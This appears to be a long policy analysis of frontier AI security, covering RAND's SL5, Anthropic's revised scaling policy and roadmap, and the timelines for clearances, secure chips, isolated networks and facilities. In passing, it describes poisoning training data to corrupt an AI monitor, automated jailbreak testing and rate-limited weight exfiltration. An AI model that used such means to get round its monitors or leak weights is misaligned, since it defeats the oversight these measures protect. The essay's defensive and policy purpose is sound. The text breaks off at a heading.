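Some people think SL5 is the wrong target because nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or because doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls them "security doomers." They can point to Iran's uranium enrichment complex at Natanz, which Israel and the United States sabotaged despite Iran's careful precautions. Thiergart concedes that the government's usual methods don't suit AI companies, because security clearances take too long, many of the essential engineers are not US citizens, and dividing information into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much.

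Brundage replies that developers should aim to protect the weights and accept that other things will leak. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even inside the company. A data centre can therefore send out answers while limiting how much data leaves each day. Organisations already guard the private keys behind secure internet traffic, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, while billions of people use systems that depend on them.

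The reply works well for weights but much less well for algorithmic secrets and sabotage. Brundage expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models, would be too costly, because an employee can memorise them. A state that stole the methods and had enough computing power could train a similar model itself. Sabotage is hard to prevent because training needs huge amounts of outside data, so a data centre can't restrict what comes in nearly as tightly as what goes out. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how an attacker could use that data to corrupt the AI system that monitors a more powerful one. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen incoming data, but say that reliably detecting hidden attacks is still an open research problem.

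Better security could even make a race worse. According to *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, coming first is worth little more than coming second if the loser can steal the winner's model. Strong security makes the lead worth more, which gives both countries more reason to race. The paper presents this as a plausible side effect, and does not claim that it is likely or that it outweighs the benefits.

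A sceptic who expects the weights to leak may prefer to prepare for a leak. Google already does so in part for models that are good at cyberattacks, and Fist and colleagues recommend investing in technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Unlike protecting the weights, such preparation also helps when a rival trains an equally dangerous model without stealing anything. IAPS puts China's AI developers roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right and the gap holds, perfect protection of the weights would keep a given capability from them for less than a year.

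This alternative is least convincing for a model that can automate AI research, because nobody can say in advance what a thief would build with it. A seven-month delay would also matter more if research were moving several times faster. The Apollo author, who expects rivals to catch up within a year unless the US government intervenes, still advises companies to build much of the secure infrastructure early. If the government did intervene, it might shut down most frontier development and partner with one company, and it would have reason to choose one that could already keep working under very tight security.

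## The case for setting goals a developer can reach in time

Whether a developer waits for a trigger or starts on a forecast, it faces the same deadline: the safeguard has to work by the time a model needs it. Karnofsky, who in 2024 had presented if-then commitments as a compromise, came to think that such a deadline does harm when the developer has no realistic chance of meeting it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's rewritten policy in February 2026, he argues that a company will reduce risk more if it sets hard goals that its staff still think they can reach.

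Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy, so this is an interested party's account. But it is a rare inside description of what happened at a company when an if-then commitment required a safeguard that would take a very long time to build.

### A deadline nobody expected to meet

Anthropic's old policy, as set out in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 was already in place. Anthropic had said much less about ASL-4 and ASL-5, but Karnofsky reports that people generally took them to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic would need that protection once a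 model could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research.

The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He also thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone, because some competitors were not far behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity, and because most people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous.

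Thiergart and colleagues have a similar view of how long the work takes. They hope to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029, two to three years after Karnofsky's essay, and conclude that developers should start immediately. Karnofsky reaches a different conclusion because of how Anthropic's staff responded to the deadline.

Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. The urgency disappeared when the company turned to ASL-4, whose goals Karnofsky calls "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

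Karnofsky says the deadline also created enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the capability threshold, its policy would force it to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's view, do little good for the public. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

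Relying on triggers can tempt developers to fudge test results, especially when a safeguard is slow to build. A company has little reason to do so if it needs four months to build a filter, but a very strong reason if it would have to halt development for two years while it built a facility.

Karnofsky compares goal-setting to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner aiming for a personal best will finish faster than one aiming for the world record. His example of a good goal is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. To protect its models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic needed busy people in many departments to cooperate, and Karnofsky believes the policy got them to do so. The policy also led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but they concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data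 can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from many small, dull fixes that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

The running analogy fits construction less well. A developer that can't finish a secure facility in two years can still finish half of it, and each month of early work shortens any later pause by a month. Karnofsky describes two options, and neither involves starting a multi-year project knowing that it will be late. His account is good evidence that a remote, all-or-nothing requirement doesn't motivate people, but weaker evidence against splitting the same requirement into steps and starting on them.

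### Company goals and industry recommendations

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out both for each of four capability thresholds. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

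The last of the four is the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed it in either of two cases:

- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress is running, or is expected to run, at double its earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would increase it 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that it would not apply the second test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

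At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thief. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which matches Google's recommendation. That level looks low for the attacker Anthropic describes, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that call for SL5. The requirement is somewhat flexible, because Anthropic would adjust it to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime.

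Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold does not set a security level. The company will complete research projects on unusually strong security, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, examine its models' behaviour, and try to break its own safeguards. It will also publish Risk Reports every three to six months that describe the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead.

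Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a model past the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. The delay would last until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. With a slow safeguard, it would probably lose the lead first. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed 30 months to build a facility, the promise would lapse about two years before the facility was ready.

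### What the goals have produced

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives the dates for the company's work. In 2024, Karnofsky imagined a roadmap that began with a forecast of when dangerous models would arrive. When Anthropic set the goals in its own roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether each one was achievable. It calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and says it will grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

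Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the earlier wordings. Together they give eight months of results.

| Goal | First target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
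| First phase of a study of isolated research environments | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", but without a focus on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met by 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Checks that training follows the principles Anthropic has published for its models | 1 October 2026 | Mostly done, then retired |
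| Jailbreak testing that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

The study of isolated environments is the closest of these to the slow safeguards. Anthropic set out to simulate, on a very small scale, how its research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. In the first phase, it was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

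On 5 May, ten days before the target date, Anthropic postponed this phase by four and a half months. It wanted the same people to work on broad hardening, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

In an October update, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had also looked at the systems that would take longest to change and listed controls, some of which it was starting to put into production. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The update doesn't estimate costs or timelines.

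This work is useful because a company can plan better when it knows which systems will take longest to change. It is also more than many developers have described in public. However, Anthropic left out the part of the study that dealt with the slowest kind of safeguard. It had passed over staff vetting even earlier. Its February list of candidate projects included a pilot programme of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, but it chose two other projects. The public roadmap is redacted, so the company may be doing more than it discloses.

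In October, Anthropic brought back physical security in another form, adding the physical security of data centres to its hardening goal because it is building more of its own. The study of isolated environments is no longer on the list of dated goals, and no goal has replaced it. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Like RAND's design for a data centre that only runs finished models, this would be easier than isolating the research and training that produce the next model.

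The clearest success was in work that AI could speed up. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the people who had tried to earn rewards for breaking the company's biological weapons filters. The system equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filter. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. AI Lab Watch recommends almost the reverse order, in which a company begins with the work that AI won't speed up.

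### Early 2027

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach the automated R&D threshold "as soon as early 2027". This is the early end of its range, not a central forecast. The statement was already in Anthropic's roadmap when Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, reviewed the roadmap in April, and it was still there in October. As of December 2026, early 2027 is weeks away.

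The target for broad hardening is 1 July 2027. If a model crossed the threshold on 1 February and Anthropic met that target, the shortfall would be five months. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time it reaches the threshold. It names several of these, including the security research projects and the comprehensive records of AI development, but not broad hardening.

Completing the hardening might not bring Anthropic to SL4 either. The company aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and the public version of the goal doesn't specify a RAND level. If the *Financial Times*'s sources are right that Anthropic is at or just below SL3, and a model reaches the threshold early, the company will have a model for which it recommends SL4 across the industry while its own security is about one level lower.

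An if-then commitment would require the company to stop at that point, while the current policy would require it to describe the risk and explain why it was continuing. If its argument relied heavily on competitors posing similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would have to approve the report.

Supporters of achievable goals can reply, probably correctly, that the old policy wouldn't have produced SL4 by February 2027 either. The two policies differ in what happens while the company falls short, and so in how much it loses by falling short.

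### Goals without a penalty

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its old promises. But he also thinks that people had relied on them, and that breaking them will make trust between companies and governments harder. If Anthropic pauses for a long time at significant cost, he will say publicly that he was wrong. In a second post on the details, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objects that Anthropic no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause. He also points out that its promises about competitors don't cover what he considers the most likely situation, in which a strong rival has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

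Karnofsky replies that people at Anthropic did the work less because of the threat of a pause than because everyone knew the company had announced a goal and its leaders supported it. So anyone who got in the way met resistance. A missed goal still embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and shows up in performance reviews. Karnofsky concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training models, and that whether it is strong enough is an open question.

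The roadmap's first eight months support both sides. Anthropic finished the jailbreak tester almost three months early, though it faced no penalty for being late. But it put more urgent work ahead of the isolated-environment study, and later did the same with the study's physical part. Neither decision clearly broke the promise not to weaken goals merely because they are too hard, since Anthropic said it had better uses for the people, and it may well have been right. But a project that takes years will compete with more urgent work almost every year, and the promise doesn't prevent Anthropic from putting that work first.

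Publishing the results also informs outsiders, who know that Anthropic set physical security aside because the company told them. GovAI thinks the roadmap makes it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are, whereas the old policy never defined its higher levels or explained in detail how the company would reach them. But GovAI also criticizes Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact, in effect "grading its own homework". A stricter assessor might have questioned Anthropic's verdict of "broadly achieved".

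In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky and a commenter called aysja also disagree about whether removing the penalty was the right response to the pressure Karnofsky described. Aysja argues that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate risk, its ability to govern itself is in serious doubt. Anthropic responded by removing the pause, which leaves it free to deploy very unsafe models. Karnofsky replies that the pressures were psychological, like the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake, and did not come from executives. He also denies that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

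Anthropic still has some reason to judge that a model falls short of the automated R&D threshold. If it declares that a model has crossed the threshold while the company is clearly ahead, it has to delay. If it does so in a heavily redacted report, it has to submit to outside review. Both are weaker reasons than a pause of several years would be.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's three-week halt that August was too short to prove him wrong, but it shows that a pause can work as a penalty when a developer can build the missing safeguard quickly. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore much stronger for security against state attackers than for filters and monitoring. But Anthropic stopped presenting the pause as a general rule for both kinds of safeguard.

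### The slowest safeguards

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is a harsh critic of Anthropic but agrees with much of Karnofsky's diagnosis. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise. He says Anthropic employees told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in such claims, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

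According to Habryka, the promise also damaged planning. When he told people that China would steal the weights of any really powerful model, they would answer that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen different strategies if they had known that prevention would take drastic measures. On this point, openly listing SL4 as something no company will promise alone is an improvement, because governments can then see that they can't count on the companies to provide it.

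But it doesn't assign the work to anyone else. GovAI notes that SL4 protection now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. It also notes that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals did less, and now begins with weaker ones, which it will raise if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the same approach, each could wait for the others. A company can design a building and vet staff while it trains models. So even if Kaplan is right that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as he told *TIME* according to Futurism, that isn't a reason to put off this work.

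Karnofsky hopes that regulation will eventually require what companies can't promise individually, but he observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody has tried. That makes jailbreak testing easier to require than SL4. If achievable goals leave out the slowest safeguards, no company will have shown that they are practical, and regulators will be reluctant to demand them. Anthropic's next policy goals, due in December 2026 and January 2027, concern outside evaluators and the pace of AI development, not who should build or pay for secure facilities.

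Habryka draws a more sweeping conclusion, that "if-then commitments are dead", and wants people to campaign for rules that would slow AI development directly. Karnofsky replies that there has been even less political support for that. Slower development would allow more time to build safeguards, which no company goal can do, but someone would still have to start building them.

GovAI makes a more modest suggestion that suits slow safeguards: Anthropic could have committed unconditionally to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. A company that can't finish a five-year project in two years can still promise to spend a certain amount on it this year, or to have a site and a design by a certain date. Such goals would pass Karnofsky's test of being ambitious but achievable, and they would make it harder to drop the physical half of a project when something more urgent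 came up. The money could still be wasted if the threat changed, and Karnofsky's warning about rigid promises applies to these goals too. But wasting a year's spending on designs and vetting would be a much smaller mistake than an unnecessary pause of several years.

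## How long the slow safeguards take

The 30-month secure facility in the earlier examples is hypothetical, and real figures are scarce. The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) covers only measures that a developer must plan years in advance, but it gives no duration for any of them. The most reliable figures for any part of SL5 come from the US government, which publishes how long it takes to vet people for secret work.

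### Buildings

The building rules in the SL5 Standard come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rulebook for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues call the equivalent areas Red Zones. Any computer with a network path to the protected models must be in one, whether in a data centre or the developer's San Francisco office. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, sound-muffling shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Everyone enters and leaves through pairs of interlocking doors, which stop a second person from slipping in behind the first. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

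Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal some of what they are processing, so the developer has to shield the whole Red Zone and filter its power supply. The racks that run protected models need their own enclosures, which cut the power of these signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels).

All this is hard to add later. Every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the shell can break the shielding, so engineers have to plan it along with the building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only way. So for some developers, the lead time starts with finding a new site.

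There is no record of how long an SL5 data centre takes to build. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo's plan for a national sprint sets a target of two to three years, but the feasibility study and pilots could easily take up most of that time before full-scale construction begins.

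Approval takes time too. Government officials accredit rooms for classified work, but the draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify a Red Zone. This avoids the wait for government accreditation, though Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also haven't settled which of the directive's rules should apply, because a developer worried only about stolen weights needs fewer of them than one that also fears sabotage. A company that started building today might therefore build to the wrong set of rules.

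### Chips

An AI chip in an SL5 data centre has to protect the model even if an attacker controls the host computer, taps the cables between chips or attacks the chip itself. It needs a secret key embedded at the factory, memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links to other chips and some way of detecting tampering. It must also run only code with an approved signature. Designers have to add these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

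Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many years the features take to develop, but recent history gives a rough indication. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview, Nevo discussed Nvidia's H100, then the only chip of its type to support confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware. The H100's security design didn't consider physical attacks, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, still had the same gap in March 2026. RAND's interviewees had agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, so a lack of interest among security experts doesn't explain the delay. The delay is consistent with a lead time of years, but it may only mean that no large customer insisted on closing the gap.

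Software can work around some of the gaps. For example, an attacker might combine several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. A developer can prevent this without the chipmaker's help by running only a small set of combined programs that it has checked in advance, though its engineers would find the system harder to work with. This would not stop an attacker who opens up the chip. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

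### Isolated networks

An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It can join several sites, but each link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the only computers allowed to access the protected weights. Researchers can't try out code interactively in an enclave. They have to get each program tested and signed before it runs there, and hardware limits how much data can leave.

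Nevo suggested a similar limit in the 80,000 Hours interview. Researchers could run whatever code they liked on a secure server, as long as it returned results at no more than about 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years. A thousand connections would cut this to two and a half years, so the developer has to cap the output of the whole enclave as well as each user's.

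The equipment is probably the smaller part of the job. A developer needs access to the weights to train a model, adjust it and study its internal workings, so it has to rebuild its tools for each of these tasks to work behind the limit. After early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It later built small prototypes of isolated environments, in 2026. Some of the design is unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at SL5.

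### People

The draft standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the employee and the employee's references. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Staffing one site around the clock would take 336 hours of their time a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. The company has to screen these employees again every 13 months.

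When screening staff, a private employer can check only the sources the law allows. Thiergart and colleagues think this may not be enough against a state trying to plant or recruit a spy, and that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Nevo also expects that employment law may need exceptions, like those for nuclear plants. It is still unclear how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, or how closely a company may monitor its employees in California and Illinois. Nobody knows how long a legislature would take to settle these issues.

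The government's own vetting gives a better idea of the time involved. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reports that contractors in late 2025 waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for the lower Secret level. The numbers come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background checks. ClearanceJobs also reports more recent waits of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. The 243 days consist of 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

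Government-wide averages are shorter. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 205 days for Top Secret clearances and 92 for Secret. But ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that those averages include very large numbers of military recruits, so the contractor figures are a closer match for AI companies' staff.

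Even these figures are probably too low for planning, because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If a company needs 20 people cleared and each has a one-in-ten chance of being a slow case, the chance that none of them is slow is 12%. The data are also unreliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruitment site's guide for employers, a December 2025 review by Congress's audit office found that 86% of agencies' vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20%.

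A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, and longer for a few applicants. Thiergart reasonably calls this too slow for companies that hire quickly, but it is much shorter than the "years" people say SL5 as a whole takes.

A developer might also have to vet more people than protecting the weights alone would require. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable research method. Few employees need to handle the weights, but a great many know something about how the company trains its models.

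### Suppliers

A developer at SL5 has to know who made its equipment and whether anyone tampered with it on the way. Under the draft, it keeps an inventory of suppliers, writes security terms into its contracts and makes suppliers pass them on to their subcontractors. It inspects critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it tests a sample to confirm that their security features work.

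Checks like these are quicker than replacing the suppliers. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the supply chain to the United States, and IAPS found that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. A private company can use the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip manufacturers, only when working on a government contract. None of these authors estimates how long it would take to find a trustworthy second source for each critical part.

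The draft calls for companies to screen training data in a separate staging area. Building that area is ordinary engineering, but screening the data reliably needs a research breakthrough, which nobody can schedule.

### RAND's five years

The best-known estimate of how long SL5 as a whole would take is RAND's five years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the figure with an "e.g.", so it is more an illustration than a forecast. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought that achieving all of it would probably require help from the national security community. It also tried to leave out anything that required new research or might prove infeasible. Five years was therefore a guess about how long engineering and construction would take, with no allowance for unsolved scientific problems.

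If the work began when RAND published, the estimated time for it would end in 2029, the later of the SL5 Task Force's two target years. But RAND wasn't sure that anyone would start without prompting, and progress since then has been uneven. RAND now thinks developers could build an SL5 data centre with proven technology, as long as it only runs finished models. Thiergart and colleagues have listed the slow measures, but the chips are still inadequate.

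The US government has started on official guidance. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, then describes the main threats and makes basic recommendations.

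The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the machines and how the machines compute and store data. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related project, and these account for most of the slow safeguards. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as groundwork for future guidelines. A developer that waited for a complete official standard before designing its facility would add the government's lead time to its own.

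| Step | Best figure | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance, contractor | 243 days | Measured by DCSA, via ClearanceJobs |
| Secret clearance, contractor | 197 days | Measured by DCSA, via ClearanceJobs |
| Top Secret clearance, government-wide | 205 days | Measured; fastest 90% of cases |
| First official draft on AI data-centre security | About 1 year | Measured from the AI Action Plan to publication; covers the computing environment only |
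| Study, pilots and full-scale secure data centres | 2–3 years | Nevo's target for a national programme |
| Security features in a new AI chip | "Years" | Judgement of Thiergart and colleagues |
| Isolated research network | More than 1–2 years | Anthropic's doubts after early discussions |
| Trustworthy suppliers for every critical part | No figure | |
| All of SL5 | 5 years | RAND's illustration from 2024 |

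### A critical path

Adding up the rows of such a table would greatly overstate the lead time, because a developer can do much of the work in parallel. A clearance takes 243 days because its stages have to be done in order. But 100 applicants don't take 100 times as long, because the agency works on many cases at the same time.

The same holds for the facility. Suppose the 30 months break down as follows. The durations are invented, except for the eight months of vetting, which is roughly how long a Top Secret clearance takes for a contractor.

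| Task | Months | Can start | Done by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a site and design the building | 6 | At once | 6 |
| Construct the building | 16 | When the design is ready | 22 |
| Obtain chips with the right security features | 24 | At once | 24 |
| Vet the staff | 8 | At once | 8 |
| Install, test and certify everything | 6 | When building, chips and staff are ready | 30 |

The tasks add up to 60 months, but the facility is ready in 30 because some of them run at the same time. The longest chain of dependent tasks, which project managers call the critical path, determines the date. Here that chain is the chips (24 months) followed by the final installation (6 months). The chain through the building takes 28 months, and the one through vetting takes 14.

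If the company paid enough to halve the construction time, the project would finish no sooner, because the new building would stand empty until the chips arrived. If it got the chips six months early instead, the project would have to wait for the building and would finish only two months sooner. Any time saved on the final installation would shorten the whole project by the same amount.

Short tasks can also cause delays. A company that left vetting until the building was finished would have its staff ready in month 30 and open the facility in month 36. If its request reached the chipmaker just after tapeout, and the next design was a year away, the chips would arrive in month 36 and the facility would open in month 42.

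### What can go faster

Vetting offers the best evidence about crash programmes, because the government has run several. The ClearanceJobs Blog's *Background Investigations* reports that the average Top Secret investigation once took 411 days, and that this had fallen to 79 by about 2020. The average then gradually rose again. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* reports a fall of 50 days, or 32%, in late 2025, which implies a drop from about 156 days to 106. The council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts the average at 57 days by the spring of 2026, the shortest in over a decade. The agency had cut its backlog by more than half during 2025.

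These figures cover only the investigation, and for contractors the decision that follows now takes longer. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. Even if AI eliminated the 97-day investigation, a contractor applying for a Top Secret clearance would still wait 146 days. More applicants can also undo the gains. Requests for new clearances have risen since February 2026, and the backlog has begun to grow again. Several AI companies applying for thousands of clearances in the same month would add to it.

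A developer can sometimes avoid the wait. The draft standard allows people to start work under extra controls while the company is still vetting them. That would help the developer meet a deadline, but it could let in someone who later fails the vetting.

Money should help with construction, though perhaps less than one would expect. The companies building AI data centres already plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, yet IAPS reports that energy shortages and permit problems, among other things, will still push many sites outside the West. Hiring more builders doesn't solve either problem. The government could do more than a company by speeding up permits or offering a site that is already secure. Nevo wants the feasibility study to check which existing government and commercial buildings engineers could convert.

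Government help could also shorten the work on chips. Nevo says US agencies have held back some of their anti-tampering technology because it is sensitive. If they licensed it to chipmakers, designers wouldn't have to reinvent it. Government contractors can already get stronger encryption devices than other companies can. A company could also pay a chipmaker for priority or a special version. But a factory can't add circuits to a finished chip, so a crash programme would still have to wait for new chips to be designed and made.

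AI labour will probably save the most time on software, by checking code, rewriting insecure parts and attacking the company's own defences to test them. Anthropic's automated jailbreak tester is an early example. AI may well also speed up chip design and the paperwork for suppliers. It can't yet do much to speed up construction, and it would be risky to let AI systems approve the security of a building meant partly to contain AI systems.

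Developers may save the most time by settling for a centre that only runs finished models, which they could have much sooner than a full SL5 research site. RAND's design for such a centre avoids the hardest problem, which is letting hundreds of researchers work on a model that none of them can copy.

### Whether it really takes years

Most of the estimates come from people who want developers to start early, and they aren't independent of each other. Nevo is the first author of RAND's report and also wrote the national plan. At least three of the experts whom RAND thanked in 2024 also contributed to the SL5 Standard: Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Phil Venables (formerly Google Cloud) and Vijay Bolina (formerly Google DeepMind). SecurityWeek's 2024 article *AI Weights* repeats the five-year figure, but its author had interviewed two of RAND's authors.

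They may still be right, since the people who know most about securing AI companies are the obvious ones to ask. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks are useful because the company no longer promises to reach the higher security levels on its own and has no interest in rushing itself. It too thought the work would take more than a year or two. But it has some interest in finding the work impractical, so its doubts aren't neutral evidence either.

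According to the official figures, vetting takes months, and the government has repeatedly shortened at least the investigation. The first draft of a partial standard took a year. Neither figure shows that a chip or a building takes three or five years. The case for a lead time of several years is instead that a chip has to be designed, manufactured and tested before anyone can install it, and that nobody has yet built a full SL5 site to learn from, when first attempts at large projects rarely finish early.

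The estimate also depends on how much security is enough, which RAND's interviewees disagreed about. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice, which would let a developer skip much of the slow work, while others thought no measures would be enough, however early a developer started. They disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity the most.

Two to five years looks like a sensible planning range for SL5 as the draft defines it, though no single number in that range is certain. The low end would need government backing and chips already well into design. A site that only runs finished models might take less time.

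### Safeguards that take months

Developers can add much of the protection they lack quickly. Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent measures and judge most of them feasible within about a year if a company makes them a priority. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, running programmes to catch disloyal insiders, and hiring outside experts to try to steal the weights. The exception is confidential computing, which they call harder than the rest. Filters and monitoring can take even less time. OpenAI strengthened both within three weeks in August 2026.

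In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo illustrates why access matters. Suppose a company is 98% sure that each of the 50 employees who can read the weights is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. With ten employees, it would be 82%. Removing access for 40 people requires no construction, but the company first has to give them another way to do their jobs. Nevo proposes software that lets them use a model for approved purposes without letting them copy it.

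A company may not finish a measure in a year even if it can. In 2024, Nevo said that even the AI companies that took security most seriously gave hundreds of people access to the weights, and that the industry had not fully carried out the basic step of keeping every copy under central control. These quick measures also reduce the work that the slow ones require, because each employee who no longer needs access to the weights is one fewer person to put through the strictest vetting.

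## How much warning a capability trigger gives

If SL5 takes two to five years to build, a developer that waits for a trigger needs it to fire that long before the danger. How early it fires depends on the size of the buffer, how often the developer tests, how much of a model's ability the tests reveal, and how fast models improve. The buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have given about ten months of warning if everything had worked as designed.

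### Turning a buffer into time

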